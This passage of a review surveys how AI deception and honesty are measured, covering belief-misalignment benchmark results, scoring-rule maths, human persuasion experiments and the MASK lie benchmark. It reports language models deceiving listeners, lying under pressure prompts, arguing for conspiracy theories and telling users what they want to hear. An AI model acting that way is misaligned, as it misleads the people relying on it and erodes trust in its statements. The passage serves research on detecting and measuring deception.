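The annotators also rated conversations as outside observers. Their ratings can show whether the score tracks what people call deception, but not whether the simulated listener's beliefs match a human listener's. Testing that takes an experiment with readers.

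### Results for eight older models

The benchmark covers eight models, all from 2024 or earlier and much less capable than those in use in late 2026. Two are base models, trained only to continue text. The other six were trained further to follow instructions, in many cases with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The table shows normalised belief misalignment when the prompt neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

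| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
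| Mistral-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that instruction training can make models more deceptive when deception helps with the task. On the house task, it raises the smaller Llama base model's score by 32% and the larger one's by 235%. On nutrition and charity, it lowers the smaller model's score by 70% and 24%, respectively.

The larger instruction-tuned Llama has a house score of 0.52 in the text but 0.67 in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because the 235% rise reported in the text matches a rise from 0.20 to 0.67, whereas a rise to 0.52 would be 160%. The model's reported average of 0.46 across the four tasks also requires 0.67. Its charity score is 0.52, so this looks like a copying error. A second table in the appendix has slightly different house scores, 0.24 and 0.68, which would make the rise 183%.

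The abstract reports that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns. This figure matches the average deception count over the four tasks, (0.364 + 0.124 + 0.170 + 0.395) / 4 = 0.263, so it is based on the judge's yes-or-no verdicts rather than on belief misalignment. The abstract also reports that RLHF-trained models deceive at "a rate of 43%", but that figure is a belief misalignment score, not a rate. In the table, the six instruction-tuned models average 0.41 and the two base models 0.43, so there is no sign that instruction training makes models more deceptive overall.

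### What an average of 0.41 means

The average of all 32 scores in the table is 0.41, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as a non-trivial level of deception. Whether 0.41 is non-trivial depends on how they converted the raw scores, which can be negative, to a scale from 0 to 1. They report that raw scores on the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5, but they don't give the conversion formula.

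The obvious method is to stretch the range evenly, so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. A conversation that didn't change the listener's accuracy would then score 0.67. The eight models average 0.42 on the house task, which corresponds to a raw score of about −0.36, so the typical listener would have finished closer to the truth. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the worst model on this task at 0.67, would have had no effect on its listeners' accuracy. The 235% rise would be the difference between improving listeners' accuracy and leaving it unchanged. Stretching the full theoretical range, from −*k*/*n* to *k*/*n*, puts "no change" at 0.5 instead, and the average would still be on the truthful side.

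The published numbers may not all come from the same formula. On the paper's project page, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues describe belief misalignment as the gap between the listener's beliefs and the world over all time steps and features, and don't mention subtracting the prior. One example in the paper fits that description better. A support agent never lies outright about a laptop but leaves the customer wrong about three of its five features, and the paper scores this 0.6, which is the share of features the customer has wrong. The agent speaks seven times, so the official formula could give at most 3/7, or 0.43. If the benchmark used distance alone, 0.41 would mean that listeners were wrong about 41% of the facts, and they might have been just as wrong before the speaker said anything.

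If negative scores were set to 0, a positive average would show that listeners had been misled. But raw house scores seldom exceed 0.5, so an average of 0.42 would then be suspiciously close to the maximum. On the evidence in the paper, 0.41 isn't enough to show that these models misled their listeners on average. Rankings of models within a single task still hold, because stretching the scores evenly doesn't change their order. Comparisons between tasks, such as the claim that deception is most frequent in the charity task, are less reliable if each task had its own range.

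### Instructions to lie and to be honest

A deception score should rise when someone tells the speaker to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues ran the same tasks with instructions such as "Lie to the buyer about the features of the house" and, separately, with instructions to be honest. The abstract reports that prompting can increase deceptiveness by as much as 31%. This matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Deal or No Deal, where the score nearly tripled from 0.16 to 0.47, a rise of 0.31 points.

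Most of the results are much less consistent. Across the 32 combinations of model and task, telling models to lie raised the score in 19, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in one. Telling them to be honest raised the score in 20 of the 31 combinations that have a result. Models scored worse when told to lie than when told to be honest in only 16 of 31 cases, about what chance would give. On the house task, they averaged 0.40 when told to lie and 0.47 when told to be honest.

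Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may lead some models to ignore the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may overcompensate with caveats. Both could be true, and an old, small model may also lie too clumsily for the listener to believe it. But the same pattern would appear if the score were noisy, or if it depended more on the listener's initial beliefs than on what the speaker did. Checking the transcripts would help separate these explanations. If the models told to lie did lie and the listener's reported beliefs hardly changed, the problem is with the listener.

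### Why absolute distance rewards certainty

The speakers in these tasks know the facts. In ordinary use a model is often unsure, which makes the way belief misalignment measures distance a problem.

Suppose the speaker's credence in a claim is *p*, and it can choose the credence *q* that the listener ends up with. If the claim is true, the listener's distance from the truth is 1 − *q*, and if it is false, the distance is *q*. From the speaker's point of view, the expected distance is

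*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The expected distance is linear in *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. Whenever *p* is below 0.5, the speaker minimizes it by moving the listener's credence to 0. With *p* = 0.3, the expected distance is 0.30 for a listener at 0 and 0.42 for one who shares the speaker's credence of 0.3. Subtracting the listener's prior distance doesn't change the speaker's best choice, because the speaker can't affect that distance.

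A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when a speaker reports its actual credence. Here, that means the best *q* should be *p*. Squaring the distance achieves this:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For a speaker at 0.3, the expected squared distance is now 0.21 if the listener also ends at 0.3, and 0.30 if the listener ends at 0.

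In the supplement example, the model's credence is 0.20, and saying "Certainly not" would leave the reader at 0.05. The expected absolute distance is 0.29 for Reply D and 0.23 for "Certainly not", so the model scores better by overstating its case. Under squared distance, Reply D scores better, at 0.163 against 0.183. Training a model to minimise absolute distance would therefore reward it for sounding certain whenever it leaned one way, which is the overconfidence that other graded scores are meant to detect. Abdulhai and colleagues use belief misalignment as a reward in reinforcement learning, but only on the house task, where the seller has no uncertainty to hide.

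Squaring has no effect if the simulated listener reports only 0 or 1, because each of those numbers equals its own square, so the listener has to report probabilities between 0 and 1. The division by the number of utterances would also have to be removed, because the speaker controls that number.

### Gullible, sceptical and mistaken listeners

Abdulhai and colleagues list ways each of their scores can fail. The deception count misses omissions, the rating penalises hedged falsehoods too little, and the falsehood count misses misleading framing. Belief misalignment can be too high if the listener misunderstands the speaker or reads too much into a minor cue, and too low if the listener is sceptical. For example, if a reader distrusts all chatbots and stays at 0.40 after Reply A, that reply scores 0 even though it is false. Abdulhai and colleagues respond that these problems don't arise because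 "we deal with a rational listener in our setup".

That is true of the listener in their equations, but the beliefs used in the actual scoring came from a language model, and two of the conversations they chose to illustrate the score suggest that it made mistakes. In the first, a nutritionist talks to a patient who starts out right about all five facts. After one message, which is only about protein, the patient's beliefs in the model's output no longer include the benefits of hydration, exercise and cutting carbohydrates. The new beliefs are identical to the patient's list of preferences, so the model may have mixed up the two. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the final score of 0.33 to a hedged remark about carbohydrates, but the patient's listed belief about carbohydrates had changed three messages earlier. The other half of the score comes from exercise, which the patient supposedly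 ends up thinking is useless, although the nutritionist called it one of the best ways to boost energy.

In the second conversation, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has little staff and has not yet helped 100 children. The score of 0.25 comes from simulation errors, though Abdulhai and colleagues present it as a success in detecting omission. The donor was wrong about both facts from the start, so they add nothing to a score that measures change. The increase comes from two other facts. One is the planned community kitchen in Kenya, which the donor supposedly stops believing in even though the worker discusses it truthfully and at length.

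The set-up also treats the facts as unrelated. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that if the facts were linked, a true statement could mislead. For example, a buyer who learns that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms. A lie could also lead to a correct belief, as when a seller calls a small house big and the buyer correctly guesses that it has many bedrooms. The researchers left out such links because human annotators would have found the conversations too hard to judge.

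Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since tested simulated listeners more directly in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, using Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the villagers try to identify them by talking. They took 1,224 messages voicing a suspicion or an accusation from 200 games between language models. They then asked 40 open-weight model configurations, playing villagers, to rate how far each message shifted their view of the accuser and of the accused, on a scale from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards wolf).

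When the models already trusted an accuser, they believed a wolf about as much as a villager. Their view of the accused moved by 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf and 0.94 when the accuser was a villager. Larger models did better with accusers they already distrusted. When such an accuser was a wolf, models of up to 4 billion parameters still moved 0.30 towards the accusation, while those of 30 billion or more moved 0.12 away from it. The same message can therefore appear to persuade or to backfire depending on which model plays the listener, so a belief misalignment score means little unless we know which model that was. Yang and colleagues tested no leading closed models, and they told each model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored the answer.

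*WOLF* (2025) also uses Werewolf, but measures whether listeners notice deception rather than whether it works on them. After each statement, the other players rate how honest the speaker seems, and a running suspicion score weights the new rating at 70% and the old score at 30%. A liar whom everyone believes therefore gets a low suspicion score.

The most direct check compares simulated listeners with people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person from a profile of their demographics and personality. When the models were also given the person's actual starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall bias. Their predictions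 for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

None of the models could reproduce people's final views without their real starting views, and the demographic and personality profiles did not consistently help. These views were matters of opinion, and reactions to a factual claim may be easier to simulate. But belief misalignment subtracts the starting belief from the final one, so an invented starting belief distorts the score even if the simulated reaction is perfect. Asking real readers for their starting beliefs would remove that error and cost much less than measuring their reaction to every reply.

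## Measuring how statements move human readers

An experiment with people directly measures how much a statement changes readers' beliefs, which a simulated listener can only estimate. It costs more, and if it is carelessly designed, researchers can mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of the statement.

### The basic experiment

The standard procedure has four steps.

1. Readers give their credence in a precisely worded claim. Without this starting figure, a reader whom the statement misled looks the same as one who was already wrong.
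2. The experimenter picks some readers at random to see the statement. The others form a control group and read or discuss something unrelated. Random choice prevents, say, the more trusting readers from all ending up in one group.
3. Everyone rates the same claim again on the same scale, because a change of wording between the two ratings could look like a change of belief.
4. The experimenter subtracts the control group's average change from the average change among those who saw the statement, then checks whether the result points towards the truth or away from it.

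In the supplement example, the reader started at 0.40 and moved to 0.75 after Reply B and to 0.45 after Reply C. Suppose a control group that read about gardening drifted from 0.40 to 0.43. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of 0.32 for Reply B, which is still large, but only 0.02 for Reply C.

Ratings are especially likely to drift when experimenters choose participants by their first rating. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, kept only people who rated their belief at or above the midpoint of the scale. Some of them probably gave a higher rating than they would have on another day, so the group's average would tend to fall on the second rating even if nobody changed their mind. A control group chosen in the same way shows how large that fall is.

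The timing of the first rating can also affect the result. Participants in this kind of study usually explain why they find a theory compelling before they rate it, and writing out the reasons may strengthen the belief. In one condition of *Just the Facts*, participants rate the theory first.

The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Half the participants had that conversation, a quarter read static information, and a quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. Comparing the first group with the pet debaters separates the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of chatting with an AI, and comparing it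 with the readers shows what the conversation adds to reading.

### Readers as forecasters

A long text makes many claims, and people may use it to answer questions it never addressed directly. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts on related questions.

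They describe the reader as a function *f* that takes a question *x* and the model's text *z* and returns a probability for each possible answer, written *f*(*x*, *z*). In their example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note about a patient and later has to diagnose the patient. After reading the note, the doctor forecasts a 20% chance of Condition A and an 80% chance of Condition B.

We can't tell from a single patient whether 80% was the right figure, so we have to collect all the notes that left the doctor 80% sure of the leading diagnosis and check whether that diagnosis was correct in 80% of those cases. This is the weakest of the three versions of calibration that Band and colleagues define. The strictest requires the doctor's whole list of probabilities to match how often each condition occurs.

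To turn the definition into a score, they use the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the doctor reads 100 notes. After 60 of them the doctor is 90% sure and is right 70% of the time. After the other 40 the doctor is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. The error is

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

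This score doesn't require a rating before the reader sees the text, or access to what the model believes. But it measures the model and the reader together, so a doctor who has learned to discount a model's overstated claims could be perfectly calibrated, like the employers in Sobel's example who discount exaggerated references. The score also doesn't measure whether a text was useful. If the doctor is always 50% sure and is right half the time, the error is zero, even though the notes haven't helped separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Band and colleagues therefore also check that readers' forecasts cover a wide range of probabilities.

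They rejected the logarithmic scoring rule for evaluation because human readers sometimes give the correct answer a probability of zero, and one such forecast makes the average loss infinite.

The human evaluation used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, trained to write paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Crowdworkers read the paragraphs and forecast the answers to trivia questions. Their forecasts were significantly better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factually accurate, and at least as accurate. On science and biomedical questions, all the readers were simulated. Readers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, which isolates the effect of the text. A doctor would combine the text with medical knowledge, and the resulting forecasts might be better or worse calibrated.

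### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

Most models don't attach percentages to their claims, so readers have to judge from the prose how likely a claim is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how well they do this. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

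The table gives calibration error, where lower is better, and discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Matched wording" is the remedy described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
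| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The choice of questions could explain some of this. Steyvers and colleagues added extra questions that the models were unsure about, and this lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% to 63%. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident whatever the explanations looked like. But PaLM 2's accuracy only fell from 51% to 50%, and its readers had the largest calibration error.

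Longer explanations made readers more confident but didn't help them spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones had 34, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Confidence rose with each step up in length. Across the three models, average discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies.

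The remedy was to match the wording to the model's confidence, so that the explanation begins "I am not sure" when confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this using ratings from people who had been shown all three levels of wording at random, keeping only the ratings where the wording fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. For GPT-3.5, however, the average over every possible pair of cut-offs was still better than the default, with a calibration error of 0.20 and discrimination of 0.65.

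The remedy did not improve the participants' own exam answers. Participants were better able to tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct them. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

A much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested confidence indicators that were unrelated to accuracy. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong; one advised watering a snake plant every day. Some screenshots also indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage or a sentence.

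Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and of incorrect ones at 3.63. High-confidence indicators raised the rating about as much as correctness did, from 3.62 to 3.77, and the effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

These effects may be small because participants had nothing to decide and saw only one static example, or because people disagree about what such a label means. In interviews, some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One participant took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked its answer. The 1-to-5 scale can't show whether readers were overconfident, since a rating of 3.7 doesn't correspond to any probability.

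In ordinary use, trusting a model is often sensible because it is often right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed that explanation by choosing questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. All six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, access to the AI had three main effects:

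- "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in one experiment with 310 people.
- Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the pooled results for participants with no money at stake.
- Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, again with no money at stake, in the one experiment that measured it.

These figures come from different groups of people, so they can't be combined. The fourth experiment gives a consistent set for people with no money at stake. "I don't know" answers fell from 32% to 2% and correct answers from 28% to 11%, so wrong answers must have risen from 40% to 87%. When participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with access to the AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time. Showing the advice automatically, rather than on request, had much the same effect on "I don't know" answers.

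Asking readers for a credence may give some of them an opinion they didn't have. Without AI, participants said "I don't know" only 17% of the time in the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, compared with 32% to 44% in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing.

### Size and direction

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows why the size of a belief shift does not measure honesty. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The three original experiments had 2,724 participants. The expanded version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth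 constrained*, adds a fourth, in which 1,272 people talked to leading models from around the start of 2026.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
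| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. This comparison is uncertain because the study had no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. But if ratings had drifted down by 2 points on their own, the true effects would be +15.6 and −10.1 points, and the model would look clearly better at promoting the theories than at countering them. Drift that affects both groups equally doesn't change the 25.7-point difference between them, so there is little doubt that the model changed people's minds.

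A measure of persuasion would give the two sets of instructions nearly the same score. However, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the model mostly misled people under one set and corrected them under the other. The size of a belief shift measures persuasion, and only its direction relative to the truth bears on honesty. Once the direction is known, the size shows how much the reader gained or lost. For the few true theories, the misleading and corrective directions are reversed, so a careful scorer has to check each claim and not just the general topic.

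Even a shift in the wrong direction doesn't prove dishonesty. In the film experiments the AI moved people a long way from the truth, but nothing suggests that it knew the right answers and withheld them. The conspiracy experiments offer better evidence about what the model knew. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its claims in favour of the theories averaged 85.6 out of 100 in the fact-check, up from 67.5. It could evidently recognise many of its false claims as false, so they were not all honest mistakes.

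The same instruction cut the rise in belief by nearly two thirds, partly because the model stopped arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations, where belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size. In each of the three original experiments, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. As with Reply B, checking the claims in those conversations one at a time finds little wrong, but the listener still ends up further from the truth.

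GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the later experiment, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. This result would be a failure if scored on persuasion but a success if scored on truth.

Average shifts also hide differences in how beliefs change. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Nor can readers' opinions of the AI replace a measurement of their beliefs. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, so this preference may not be general.)

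### Questions with no agreed answer

A shift in readers' views cannot be scored against the truth when people disagree about what the truth is, as they do about whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. For such questions, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then state their views again. If a conversation with an AI moves people in the same direction as the poll did, that is some reassurance about the AI's influence.

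The benchmark uses four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls cover 65 proposals on topics such as tax, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues then assigned 4,088 other Americans to talk to one of six models. Three quarters of them discussed one of the poll topics and a quarter discussed travel.

Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the AI conversations too. The association was statistically significant for proposals about US politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among people who had discussed travel. The six models had very similar effects. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on US politics by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the AI conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). This may be because models tend to tell users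 what they want to hear, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The standard is open to several objections, many raised by its creators. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. A different sample of citizens might have changed their opinions differently. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model with better information than the poll's participants could rightly move people the other way and would score worse for it.

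A correlation also ignores some kinds of undue influence. If a model moved people in the same directions as the poll but five times as far, the correlation would be perfect. It would also stay the same if the model added one point of support to every proposal.

For honesty, the most serious problem is that a model could match the poll by using false or one-sided arguments. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept this and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models lead people to believe true information. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but they do not treat a perfect correlation as the goal, and they advise against training models to maximise it.

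### Human readers compared with simulated ones

Human ratings of short answers are not very expensive. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants $5 or $8 each, about $2,100 in total for 12,040 ratings, or 17 cents per rating before recruitment fees. The larger cost comes from needing many readers, because people vary so much. The margins of error in Costello and colleagues' first experiment imply that individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, if the two groups were about the same size. With that much variation, an experimenter needs about 250 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, the size of the shift from Reply C. At 17 cents a rating and two ratings per reader, testing one reply costs about $170. This is affordable for checking a score on a few dozen replies, but not for scoring the many thousands that a model produces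 in training.

Experiments that mislead people also have to correct the false beliefs they create. Costello and colleagues gave participants a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims. After this conversation in the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory believed it 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

Simulated readers cost far less than human readers and give more consistent answers, but their errors are harder to remove than the noise in the average of human answers, which shrinks as more people are recruited. Running the same simulation again won't correct any bias in it.

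Direct evidence on whether simulated readers respond like human readers is mixed, and task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. In Band and colleagues' trivia experiment, the calibration results for human and simulated readers matched closely. But many of the paragraphs stated their own percentages, and readers had been told to set aside what they knew, so much of the task was copying a number. Pohl and colleagues set a harder task, predicting how particular people would react to arguments, and their simulations were much less accurate. Most of the models predicted too many neutral views and too few extreme ones. People also disagreed with each other much more than the models did about which comments were convincing. A simulation can therefore get the average shift right and still miss a minority of readers whom a statement badly misleads.

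Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to combine the two methods. Simulated users would test each new model, and an experiment with people would follow only if the results looked abnormal. This would save money, but it would miss any model whose influence looks normal in simulation but is abnormal with people. Repeating the experiment with people for a random sample of the models that looked normal would show how often that happens.

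## Comparing what a model says with what it believes

A listener score cannot separate a lie from a mistake, because Reply A ("Yes, it relieves anxiety") gets the same score whether the model's credence in the claim is 0.20 or 0.90. Better information would probably fix a mistake, but not a lie. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the model's statement with what it believes.

### The supplement replies measured against belief

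The table repeats the belief misalignment calculation with three targets: the truth (0), the model's credence of 0.20 and, for comparison, a credence of 0.90. A positive number means the reply moved the reader's belief away from the target.

| Reply | Reader's credence (0.40 before) | Target: the truth | Target: credence of 0.20 | Target: credence of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, it relieves anxiety" | 0.85 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
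| B: "In one trial, people who took it felt less anxious" | 0.75 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| C: "It might help a little, I'm not sure" | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| D: "Probably not, the placebo group improved as much" | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| "Certainly not" | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.05 | +0.35 |

Replies A, B and C score the same against a credence of 0.20 as against the truth, because they raise the reader's credence and both targets are below 0.40. Switching targets affects the replies that lower the reader's credence. "Certainly not" scores worse than Reply D against the model's credence, because it leaves the reader's credence below the model's. If the model's credence were 0.90, every score would change sign, and Reply A would match that credence best.

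### Eliciting a belief

To use the table, researchers need to know the model's credence. They usually find it by asking a neutral question, one that doesn't push the model toward either answer. They ask several times because answers are generated partly at random, so a single one could be a fluke. Some also ask in a new conversation so that earlier instructions don't influence the answer.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as a stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and dropped questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. This makes it more likely that a later false statement contradicts the model's default belief, but it excludes lies on questions where that belief is wrong.

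Requiring consistent answers can also discard uncertain beliefs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.20 that the supplement works, and each of its answers independently has a 20% chance of saying so. The chance that three answers all agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and for five answers it is 0.33. A three-answer check would therefore find no belief about half the time, and in those cases Reply A could not count as a lie. A model that always gives the answer it thinks is more likely would pass every time, but the check would not show how sure it was.

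### MASK

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues applies this approach to 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The test has five steps.

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false. The output might be a press statement or a grant proposal.
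2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief".
3. A language-model judge works out which answer each response gives. A remark such as "some people say" doesn't count as a clear answer.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the statement is a lie. If they match, it is honest. Evasive responses and cases with no belief are neither.
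5. The program separately compares the belief with the facts, which gives the model's accuracy.

In some examples the prompt supplies the relevant fact, so step 2 is unnecessary. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they try to build that intent into the scenarios and don't test for it. They also exclude lies of omission, so Reply B would not count as a lie.

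The table shows the percentage results for five of the models they tested. The "neither" column is 100% minus the honest and lying percentages.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

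Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They also tended to have lower honesty scores, defined as the share of responses that were not lies, with a correlation of −0.60. But small models can score well because they seldom have a consistent belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, lied least often but was also honest least often. When Ren and colleagues left out cases with no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. The results therefore show that larger models were not more honest, but are weaker evidence that they were less honest.

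Some newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, honesty scores ranged from 42.4% to 96.3% in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, in a mode that reasons before answering, scored 95.3% and was in a four-way statistical tie for first place. That mode also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%. Evasive answers and missing beliefs still count towards the honesty score, and Scale Labs reports that they make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. At those rates, a model that scored 96% would be explicitly honest in only 61% to 71% of its responses.

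MASK still sorts statements into categories, so a false statement counts as one lie whether the model was nearly certain it was false or only leaned that way. The ten-attempt version could provide a kind of degree, the share of attempts that are lies. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples with one attempt and at least once on 63.0% with ten, so on some examples it lies only part of the time. This share would measure how often a model lies, but not how far each statement is from what it believes.

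### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They take a set of statements, measure the model's credence in each, and record whether the model claims that the statement is true (1) or false (0). The index depends on the correlation *r* between credences and claims:

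Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average credence in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average credence in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the credences is σ, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. Liang and colleagues measure a credence by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability it assigns to the answer's first word or word fragment. This gives a number between 0 and 1 without repeated sampling.

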